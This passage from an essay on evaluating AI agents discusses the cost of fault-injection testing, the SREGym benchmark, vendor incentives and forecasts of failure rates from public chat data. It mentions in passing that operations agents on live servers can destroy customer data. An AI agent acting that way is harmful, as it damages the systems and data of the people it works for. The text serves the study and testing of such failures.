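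Market feedback comes from customers complaining, leaving or suing, whereas practice happens only if the vendor chooses to pay for it. Running the tests can be cheap. Gao and colleagues estimate that all 36 attempts cost $58 with Fable 5 and no more than $194 with any combination. The larger expense is probably building realistic environments and fixing the problems the tests reveal. A vendor that bears only a few percent of the cost of the damage its agents cause has little financial reason to search for rare failures, unless buyers can see that it has done so.

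Published benchmark scores could let buyers learn which agent is better without waiting for a disaster. Clark and colleagues say that companies used SREGym when releasing the on-call agent Devin Oncall and Scout 1.0, a model from the monitoring company Datadog. But vendors who compete on SREGym will mostly improve diagnosis and repair. To compete on protecting data, they would need a benchmark that subtracts points for destroying it.

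Some of the funding for this work is noncommercial. SREGym's supporters include the US National Science Foundation and the nonprofit Laude Institute, along with research programs run by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Outsiders can build their own fault-injection tests, but they can't easily replay real use. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally have no access to private conversations, so the most informative evidence often stays with the model's developer. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful for chatbots, but WildChat doesn't include agents' work on live servers. A firm that wants a forecast for an operating agent has to rely on the vendor's or replay its agents'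 past sessions in a copy of its own systems.
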